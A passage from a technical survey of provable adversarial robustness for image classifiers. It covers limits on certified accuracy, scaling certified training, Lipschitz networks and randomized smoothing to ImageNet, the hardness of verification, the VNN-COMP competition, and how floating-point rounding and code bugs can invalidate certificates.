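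Separation between classes also fails to explain differences in robustness within MNIST. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares three versions of the dataset: the original, one with every pixel forced to black or white, and one with blurred digits. Even with the first two rescaled so that their distances between classes matched those of the blurred version, classifiers were less robust on the blurred digits. This would be expected if extreme pixel values themselves improve robustness.

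### Too little data, or too little usable capacity?

Yang and colleagues blame training methods that generalise poorly. Networks trained to resist attacks did much better on their training images than on new ones, and adding dropout narrowed the gap. This suggests a shortage of data, as do the roughly logarithmic gains from extra images that Prach and Lampert measured under ℓ2.

MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 have training sets of similar size, so the number of images alone cannot explain why results on CIFAR-10 lag behind those on MNIST. If data is the problem, it is because photographs vary in more ways than centred digits do, including lighting, background, viewpoint and the object itself, so the same number of images covers less of the possible variation.

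For networks trained with interval bounds at 8/255, however, a lack of data may not be the problem. *CTBENCH* strengthened a penalty on large weights until training and held-out accuracy roughly matched. A network that does about as badly on its training images as on new ones is underfitting. The penalty causes some of this underfitting, but in the one case with published figures, IBP at 2/255, removing it changed certified accuracy by only half a percentage point.

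The network seems to have enough neurons but to use too few of them. *CTBENCH* measures the share that are active on clean images. On MNIST at 0.3, the better methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, keep more neurons active than IBP does. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, adversarial training keeps more active than IBP, but no other certified training method does. The networks trained for large radii also have interval bounds much closer to exact, and Mao and colleagues showed that this heavily constrains the weights. Networks can tolerate those constraints on MNIST because a simple function already solves it, but apparently not on CIFAR-10.

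This account is still partly conjecture, because the share of active neurons is an effect of how training went, and on MNIST at 0.1 the better methods have fewer active neurons than IBP. SortNet provides some independent support, since it does better at 8/255 with a design that has no interval bounds to tighten.

### Does label uncertainty cap CIFAR-10 at 67%?

Some images are ambiguous, and no training method can remove this ambiguity. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that it limits the certified robust accuracy of any classifier. They put the limit for CIFAR-10 at 67.49%, but their experiment used a radius of 2/255, so this is not the limit for 8/255.

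The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. If a blurry picture is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, the best possible answer is wrong 30% of the time, and averaging this error over all pictures gives the Bayes error. A robust classifier must also give the same label to every point in the ball around an image, so labels conflict where the balls around cats and dogs overlap. Zhang and Sun describe this as blurring each class's distribution by the shape of the ball, and prove that blurring can never lower the Bayes error. They then count every image whose ball crosses the boundary between the blurred classes as an error, and add the error that ambiguity still causes among the other images.

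Suppose that, in one dimension, cats are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and dogs from 0 to 1. A classifier that splits them at 0 makes no errors, but at a radius of 0.1 it can't be certified on the animals within 0.1 of the boundary, which are 10% of the total. If a gap of 0.2 separated the two groups, a classifier that split them at the middle of the gap could be certified on every animal.

The reasoning is sound if one knows the distributions, but nobody knows them for CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each known image and sums them. With 5,000 images per class in 3,072 dimensions, narrow bumps leave almost no probability where new images fall, and wide ones make the classes overlap. The answer can therefore depend on the width of the bumps.

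Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart. Balls of radius 2/255 meet only when their centres are within 0.016 of each other, so those around the actual images do not overlap. Ambiguous labels explain only a little of the predicted loss of 32.5 points. Human annotators disagreed to some extent about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they saw, but Zhang and Sun's own estimates of the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, are between 3.1% and 5.2%. Most of the rest of the predicted loss must come from the estimated densities.

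Results have also reached the supposed limit of 67.49%. The best deterministic network at 2/255, AD-CERT's, is 2.4 points below it, but Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% at this radius in 2019 through randomized smoothing. That is only 0.7 points above the limit and the best of many runs, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the CNN7 network that *CTBENCH* trained with PGD keeps 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255, and larger networks keep about 74% at 8/255. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but for the limit to hold, AutoAttack would have to miss adversarial examples on a large share of images. The 67.49% is better read as a property of the density estimate than as a limit of CIFAR-10. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to a weaker guarantee that lets a small share of perturbations change the answer,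 and finds that the limit rises with that share.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates the limit on robust accuracy differently and gets a much higher one. In some high-dimensional distributions, any region that holds 5% of the data is within a small distance of nearly all the rest, so a classifier with 5% errors would be vulnerable almost everywhere. The researchers searched for regions without this property. On SVHN they found one that held 8.8% of the test images, and only 10.2% after they enlarged it by 0.01 in every direction. A classifier that erred only in that region would have a robust accuracy of about 90%, compared with the 62.4% that IBP certified. The search ignores the labels, so it does not show that such a classifier could be trained, but it does show that the geometry of the images alone does not force the observed loss of accuracy.

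### The gap to attack-tested networks

The networks with the highest accuracies at 8/255 have no certificates. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 74% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 32 points above the certified record.

Most of that gap comes from scale. Without extra data, the best adversarial training of CNN7 in *CTBENCH* reaches 42.48% attacked accuracy, less than a point above SortNet's certified accuracy of 41.78%. The other 31 or so points come from replacing a small network trained on 50,000 images with much larger ones trained on vast numbers of generated images. Larger networks and generated images have helped certified defences little at this radius. Generated images raised SortNet's record by only 1.4 points.

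The 2024 study also fitted curves to predict how accuracy under attack grows with network size, data and computation. The curves level off near 90%, but getting far beyond 74% by scale alone would be impractical, according to the study. In a small test, the researchers showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%. Some of these images no longer looked like their original class, so the original label was arguably wrong.

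If that estimate is right, a perfect score at 8/255 is not a sensible target, but the certified record could still more than double before reaching the ceiling. Nobody knows how much of the 32-point gap reflects real robustness, because the 74% could fall if someone finds a stronger attack.

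## How far do provable defences scale to larger images?

Nearly all the certified accuracies so far are for images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller. On larger images, results vary widely among the three families of methods. Certified training has reached 64 by 64 pixels, where it certifies 14% to 28% of images against changes of one grey level. 1-Lipschitz networks run on full-size photographs, but with low accuracy. Randomized smoothing certifies most full-size photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 1, though it is usually tested on only a small sample.

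The larger datasets are TinyImageNet, with 100,000 training images in 200 classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, but many certified results use a version shrunk to 64 by 64. The table's last column gives the ℓ2 radius needed to cover an ℓ∞ change of one grey level.

| Dataset | Values per image | Classes | ℓ2 radius covering ℓ∞ 1/255 |
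|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 0.22 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 200 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1,000 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1.52 |

### Certified training at 64 by 64 pixels

The usual ℓ∞ radius for these datasets is 1/255, half the smaller of the two usual CIFAR-10 radii. The next table gives TinyImageNet results as listed in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The figures for IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP come from the retuned networks in *CTBENCH*.

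| Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 25.69% | 18.18% |
| IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS, whichever is better | 30.63% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Combining attacks with interval bounds helps here, as it did on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but the best three methods are within half a percentage point of each other, about one standard error on 10,000 test images. SABR's figure is low mostly because of tuning. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, which uses different code and settings, reports averages of 41.13% clean and 26.46% certified accuracy for four SABR networks, level with MTL-IBP in the same code.

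The same study has better evidence that an attack-trained teacher helps. Over six runs, adding such a teacher to CC-IBP raised average certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61% and clean accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86%, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

Certified accuracies on TinyImageNet are low more because the networks classify poorly than because their robustness is hard to prove. AD-CERT's teacher, a seven-layer network with adversarial training and no certificate, classifies only 46.78% of clean images correctly and 33.16% under attack. The student's certified accuracy is only five points below the teacher's accuracy under attack. At this small radius, even a network trained only against attacks can be certified on some images. A complete verifier certified CC-Dist's teacher on 17.4% of the first 500 TinyImageNet images, compared with 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

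On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, also at 1/255, certified accuracy was 8.73% in 2020. SortNet raised it to 9.54% in 2022. In 2024, De Palma and colleagues reached 13.30% with Exp-IBP, which is related to MTL-IBP but multiplies powers of the attack and interval losses instead of adding the losses. CC-Dist now averages 14.12% over six runs, against 13.56% for CC-IBP without a teacher. CC-Dist's clean accuracy is 28.62%, while its teacher's was 40.30% in the one run for which the paper compares the two, so certification reduces clean accuracy more here than on TinyImageNet.

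That comparison also shows how misleading a small test set can be. The CC-Dist student's certified accuracy was 5.6% on the first 500 ImageNet images, compared with an average of 14.12%, and the gap is much too large to be due to chance. The images are probably stored in class order, in which case the first 500 cover only ten of the 1,000 classes. On TinyImageNet, the first 500 images give an overestimate, with 32.6% certified.

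### 1-Lipschitz networks on full-size ImageNet

Networks with bounded ℓ2 sensitivity are easy to test on full-size photographs because they certify an image in a single pass, but they are hard to train to be accurate. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with its predecessors on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, which is usual for Lipschitz methods, and at a radius of 1, which is usual for smoothing. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent.

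| Network | Parameters | Generated data | ℓ2 36/255 | ℓ2 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83M | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The two LipNeXt results in each row come from separate networks, each trained for radii of up to 1.5 times the test radius. The network trained for the larger radius has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the other.

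At radius 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more than BRONet trained without generated data, but only half a point more than BRONet trained with it, although LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters. Nobody has reported results for LipNeXt trained with generated ImageNet images, which might widen the gap again. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads by eight points, but the only model to compare it with is a small LiResNet.

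An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is also a much weaker guarantee on a large image. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size changes each value in an ImageNet image by less than a tenth of a grey level, compared with two thirds of a level on CIFAR-10.

LipNeXt's design makes these network sizes practical. On a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, one pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, a network a twelfth the size. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which prevent it from fully using fast low-precision arithmetic. LiResNet occasionally overflows in low precision, so Hu and colleagues had to train it with 32-bit numbers.

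### Does a larger network certify more?

Hu and colleagues measured how certified accuracy grows with network size by training LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certifying it at an ℓ2 radius of 1. In one series they fixed the depth at 32 layers and varied the width (the number of channels), and in the other they fixed the width at 2,048 and varied the depth. Each row of the table has about twice as many parameters as the row above it.

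| Width (32 layers) | Clean | Certified | Depth (width 2,048) | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each time the parameters were doubled by widening the network, certified accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Adding layers helped less and less, and going from 64 to 128 gained nothing. With a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best, reaching 30.0% certified accuracy, compared with 28.6% for 8 layers and 28.9% for 128.

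These gains are steady but small. With all 1,000 classes, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 points at a radius of 1.

A larger network also helps only if its architecture can make use of the extra parameters. On TinyImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of images at ℓ2 radius 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 64 million certified 32.0%. Enlarging that LipNeXt to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three usual radii, to 35.0%, 25.9% and 18.0%. On CIFAR-10, the same enlargement lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Robust overfitting seems to matter less on TinyImageNet, perhaps because that dataset has twice as many training images and is much harder to fit.

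On TinyImageNet, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 18.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. On a 64-by-64 image, that radius covers an ℓ∞ change of 0.97 grey levels, so 18.0% is very nearly a lower bound on LipNeXt's certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 1/255. AD-CERT, a certified training method that uses interval bounds, reaches 28.19% at the same ℓ∞ radius. Networks trained with interval bounds therefore have the better ℓ∞ guarantee at this image size.

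### Smoothing on ImageNet

Smoothing has a large advantage on ImageNet because it can use any classifier, including one pretrained on a vast number of photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified about 39% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1 in 2019, and Salman and colleagues reached 45% later that year. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 54.3% with a diffusion denoiser.

Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier against the denoiser's worst errors and compared it with reruns of Carlini's method:

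| Method | ℓ2 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, no further training | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Denoising, fine-tuned classifier | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

They certified only 100 images, so each image is worth one percentage point and the lead at radius 2.0 is a single image. The standard error at 64% is almost five points. The new training leads at every radius, but the six comparisons use the same 100 images, so they are not independent evidence. The reruns also differ from Carlini's published results, which included 71% at radius 0.5 with a different classifier.

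Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as the state of the art, but their ImageNet table omits DensePure, a 2022 method that denoises each noisy copy of an image several times and takes a vote. DensePure's reported certified accuracy is 67.0% at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2, both slightly higher than theirs. Given the small sample, neither method is clearly ahead.

Small samples are normal in this literature because smoothing takes so many passes through the network to certify each image. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, and Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing papers test at most 1,000. Even with only 10,000 noisy copies per image, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take 500 million passes through a diffusion model and a classifier, compared with 50,000 passes through a single 1-Lipschitz network.

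However, sampling error cannot explain smoothing's lead over deterministic methods. At radius 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 64% of images with 79% clean accuracy, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4% with 41.0% clean accuracy. If each doubling of LipNeXt's size kept adding 1.3 points, it would need more than thirty doublings to reach 64%. Pre-training explains part of the gap, since LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone. Hu and colleagues leave training on large sets of captioned images to future work.

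### Why depth is a problem for intervals

AD-CERT and CC-Dist still use the seven-layer CNN7 on larger images, although ordinary ImageNet classifiers often have fifty layers or more. Certifiable networks are hard to make deeper partly because the error of interval bounds grows with depth.

For example, take a layer that turns two numbers p and q into (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. Applying it twice gives back the original pair, so a stack with an even number of these layers changes nothing. But interval arithmetic multiplies the width of the bounds by √2 at every layer, so the intervals are 16 times too wide after 8 layers and about 34 million times too wide after 50. The same layer is ideal for an ℓ2 network because it preserves length.

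Training can avoid such layers, as IBP does, but this lowers accuracy. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that networks with tight interval bounds can still represent good classifiers. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. So if a continuous scoring function separates the classes robustly with some margin, there is a ReLU network that interval bounds can certify on the same images.

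The theorem does not give a practical way to find that network. Its proof builds the function from small bumps on a grid over the input space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Even for a 28-by-28 image, the resulting network would be far too large to build.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), by the same three researchers, proves negative results about interval analysis. For any network that classifies three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is consistent with the first theorem, which lets the network depend on the task and allows its bounds to be off by δ. The 2021 result starts with a fixed network and then finds a statement that interval analysis cannot prove for it. Three points are enough because they can require a function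 to rise and then fall, which takes paths of opposite sign through the network.

Their second result is stronger but covers only networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points at least 2 apart that no such network can both classify correctly and be proved robust on at radius α using intervals. The number of points needed grows in proportion to 1/α. A perfectly robust classifier exists for these points, since balls of radius α around them do not overlap. The obstacle is the combination of intervals and a shallow network. Extra layers may remove it, but they can also make the interval errors larger.

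Tighter relaxations have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024) considers methods that relax each neuron separately, including the triangle relaxation that Wong and Kolter used. For every ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, even the tightest of these methods fails to give exact bounds on some box of inputs. An ℓ∞-distance neuron computes a maximum directly, without ReLUs. None of these theorems quantifies certified accuracy for real images, and none applies to verifiers that use branch and bound.

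### How the number of pixels affects smoothing under ℓ∞

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius, which is divided by √d to convert it to ℓ∞, where d is the number of values in the image. For a full-size ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, seven times its value on CIFAR-10. Using this conversion, Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% of ImageNet images at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 in 2019. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99/255, and 29% at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, which converts to just under 2/255.

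Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 in this way would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 10,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.2 times the noise level σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.8, almost four times the range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise do not escape this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every possible base classifier. They proved that the average squared noise on at least 99% of the pixel values must be no smaller than a constant times

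dε²(1 − δ)/δ²,

where δ is the lead of the winning class over the runner-up. The typical noise per pixel must therefore grow in proportion to ε√d, just as it does for Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) contains a similar limit for certificates that use only the class frequencies under noise.

Both results apply only to guarantees that must hold for every base classifier with the observed vote. A certificate that used more information about the network, such as how fast the vote changes around the image, could in principle do better. Both results also constrain the noise rather than the accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger images can tolerate more noise.

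A CIFAR-10 image can be enlarged sevenfold in each direction, to 224 by 224 pixels, by repeating every pixel 49 times. A network can average each block of 49 copies, which reduces independent noise by a factor of seven. It can therefore tolerate seven times as much noise and certify an ℓ2 radius seven times as large. Since √d also grows sevenfold, the ℓ∞ radius is unchanged. Real photographs gain some new detail at higher resolution, but neighbouring pixels still carry much of the same information. This may be one reason why Hedayatnia and colleagues certify a larger share of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet than the 46.6% they reach on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Their ImageNet classifier is also much stronger.

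### Why transformers are hard to certify

Many of the best image classifiers are transformers, which divide the picture into patches and represent each one as a list of numbers called a token. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of tokens. Brau and colleagues explain that, because of these products, standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

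Three single-number tokens, s, c and −c, are enough to show this. With all learned weights set to 1, the first token's new value is the average of s, c and −c, weighted in proportion to exp(s²), exp(sc) and exp(−sc). Near s = 0, this value changes (1 + 2c²)/3 times as fast as s does. The factor is 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100, and it grows without limit as c increases.

Pixel values are bounded, so an attention layer in an image classifier could still have a finite Lipschitz constant over the inputs it can receive. But a factor of 67 per layer, multiplied over a dozen layers, would reduce the certified radius to almost zero.

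Brau and colleagues describe several attempts to fix this. One replaces the products with negative squared distances. This gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with the number of tokens, so the bound is weaker for larger images, which have more patches. LipsFormer (2023) replaces every part of the transformer with a Lipschitz version, including the normalisation layers, whose sensitivity can grow without limit when a token's values are nearly equal. According to Brau and colleagues, these designs mainly make training more stable, and no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

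That judgement concerns Lipschitz bounds. Smoothing needs no bound on the network's sensitivity and works with unmodified transformers. Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet classifier is a transformer with 87 million parameters. LipNeXt instead mixes information between patches by shifting channels.

### The cost of complete verification

Verifying a ReLU network exactly means deciding whether any perturbation breaks the property being checked, a problem that Katz and colleagues proved NP-complete in 2017. A proposed perturbation is easy to check, but finding one or proving that none exists can be very hard.

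The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" needs at least one of its three parts to be true. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Fractions could cheat, since three parts worth a third each would also give 1. To prevent this, the network adds

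ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9)

for every variable x, which reaches its maximum of 0.1 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can reach its highest conceivable value only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always settle such questions quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly as well.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* notes that the worst-case running time of known complete verifiers grows exponentially with network size. Verification is rarely that slow in practice, especially after certified training, but larger images usually require networks with more neurons, and so more unstable neurons for branch and bound to split.

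Verification time is already noticeable at 64 by 64 pixels. CC-Dist's verifier can run for up to 600 seconds per image, and about 4% of ImageNet images withstand attack but are not proved robust. Across all 50,000 validation images, running the verifier to its time limit on those cases alone would take about 350 hours.

### What verifiers attempt in competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers now run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, which range from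 aircraft collision avoidance to image classification. The table gives the sizes of four image benchmarks from 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8M | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6M | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
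| VGG16 | 138M | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

α,β-CROWN came first in 2026. Second was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple came ninth. It tries an attack and then linear bounds, without any branch and bound, so part of the competition is within reach of much cheaper methods.

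In these rankings, the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points however few problems it solves, and the others are scored relative to it, so the rankings do not measure how much of each benchmark the tools can solve. Proving a property and finding a counterexample earn the same credit, so a tool that solves many problems may have proved robustness in only a few.

The benchmarks include VGG16, a 2014 network for full-size ImageNet photographs that has almost forty times as many parameters as the TinyImageNet network. At least eight of the 13 tools attempted it. The benchmark transformers have only about a thousandth as many parameters as Hedayatnia and colleagues' classifier. One entrant, NNV, also has a statistical method for larger networks and inputs, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. Even when exact verification of VGG16 succeeds, it is far too slow for measuring certified accuracy,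 since at twenty minutes per image, one machine would need almost two years to check the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

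## Can a certificate be wrong, and what does it leave out?

Nearly all the certificates described so far are theorems about a network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round almost every result to a fixed number of digits, and the verifier is itself a program that may have bugs. A certificate can therefore be false in practice even if the mathematics behind it is right. (Two other kinds of failure are the cascades of 2018, whose proofs did not cover the combined classifier, and the small chance of error that randomized smoothing accepts for each image.)

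### How rounding can undo a proof

A network's computed scores differ slightly from their exact values because computers round, and the rounding error depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 100 in that order, it gets 101, which is exact. If it starts from 100, each sum rounds back to 100. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, but a neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and even the number of images in a batch. If the exact margin at some perturbed image is barely positive, the computed margin can therefore be negative.

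Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues can wrongly certify an image as robust. They tested small networks on 32 images each from MNIST, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and CIFAR-10, at 2/255, using five ways of computing a convolution. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and convolution method, 66 of them on CIFAR-10, they found a perturbation that changed the prediction after the verifier had ruled one out.

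The failures occurred on altered images that lay almost exactly at the limit of what the verifier would accept, not on ordinary test images. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to such failures because their bounds leave no margin for error. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the altered ones.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tampered with MNIST networks to make them behave differently depending on the machine, then tested eight verifiers on them, including MN-BaB and β-CROWN. The same network could have 98.11% accuracy on one system and 0.11% on another. Every verifier missed the tampering in at least two of the four tests. This is a serious problem for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier, but neither study shows that rounding has inflated a published certified accuracy.

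### Why one CIFAR-10 figure fell from 46% to 19%

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how many certificates are lost when certification accounts for rounding. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 (the usual 36/255), the share of test images with a certificate fell from 46.12% in real arithmetic to 18.90% in 32-bit floating point. The network is fully connected, with eight hidden ReLU layers and a clean accuracy of 57.74%.

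A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical inputs can still get outputs that differ by a whole rounding step. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds two allowances. The certificate requires

margin > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the ball.

Both allowances grow with the size of the numbers the network handles. A CIFAR-10 image has a typical Euclidean length of 29.2, or 207 times the radius. On average, the two allowances together are 1.09 times Lε, so they roughly double the margin a certificate needs. On a set of handwritten characters, where the images are 35 times as long as the radius, the same architecture lost only 1.16 points.

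The hybrid version replaces some of these worst cases with measurements. It runs the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, measures how far the two results differ at the image, and adds a small bound for the error in the 64-bit run. A further step uses the measured sizes of the neurons' outputs to tighten the bound for the rest of the ball. The table gives the results in per cent, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 for MNIST.

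| Certificate | MNIST, certified accuracy | CIFAR-10, share certified | CIFAR-10, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arithmetic | 95.40 | 46.12 | 35.95 |
| 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 95.17 | 18.90 | 16.96 |
| 32-bit, measured at the image | 95.28 | 30.14 | 25.57 |
| 32-bit, neuron outputs measured too | 95.31 | 32.95 | 27.52 |

The drop on CIFAR-10 seems to come from looser bounds rather than real failures. Murray attacked every test image that had a real-arithmetic certificate, searching for another 8-bit image within the radius that the 32-bit network would classify differently. The attack found none on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST. It could have missed some, but it found failures when Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic treats the altered network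 as identical to the original, whereas Murray's certifier certified nothing on the altered network.

We can learn little from these figures about the record-holding networks, because the certifier handles only fully connected networks. At 16-bit precision it certifies no images, which could become a problem as designers turn to faster, low-precision arithmetic.

### What the remedies cost

The standard precaution is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed this way contain the deployed network's outputs if the verifier follows the same order of operations at the same precision. If the order is unknown, the bounds may miss some outputs. In the example above, a verifier that adds the small numbers first makes no rounding error, so even with outward rounding its interval contains only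 101, while a machine that adds in a different order gets 100. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

Outward rounding can also make bounds very loose. Murray compared the new certifier with GPUPoly, which uses linear relaxation and allows for rounding in every product. On the CIFAR-10 network, GPUPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41.26% with real-arithmetic bounds to 0.02% in its 32-bit mode. Even a more generous version, which undercounted the rounding errors, reached only 3.00%. (GPUPoly was proving a weaker guarantee, for an ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball.)

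Jia and Rinard discuss several other remedies. One is to verify a radius of 0.1 but claim only 0.09999, which barely weakens the claim but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Another is to use an exact solver, but this would be slow, and the result would hold only for a network that also uses exact arithmetic. A more promising option is to restrict weights and neuron outputs to a grid coarse enough for rounding to remove every small error, so that the network and the verifier agree exactly. However, researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

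### Certifiers with machine-checked code

A correct method can still have a faulty implementation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two bugs in the published code of GloRo, the Lipschitz method that trains with an extra "not certified" class. One made the code greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant of some networks with small weights. On an MNIST network modified to trigger this bug, the code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images. The other bug made the code certify any image whose class scores were all equal, at any radius.

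GloRo's power iteration also approaches a layer's largest singular value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. For a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, the true value is 2. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58, 1.96 and then 1.997. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and approaches the value from above. For the same matrix, it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, all safe bounds.

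The verified certifier is written in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding error. Its certified accuracy is almost the same as that of GloRo's unverified code. On the same MNIST network at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of images and GloRo's code certified 95.76%. Certifying an image takes about eight milliseconds, but computing the Lipschitz constants for the CIFAR-10 network takes tens of hours.

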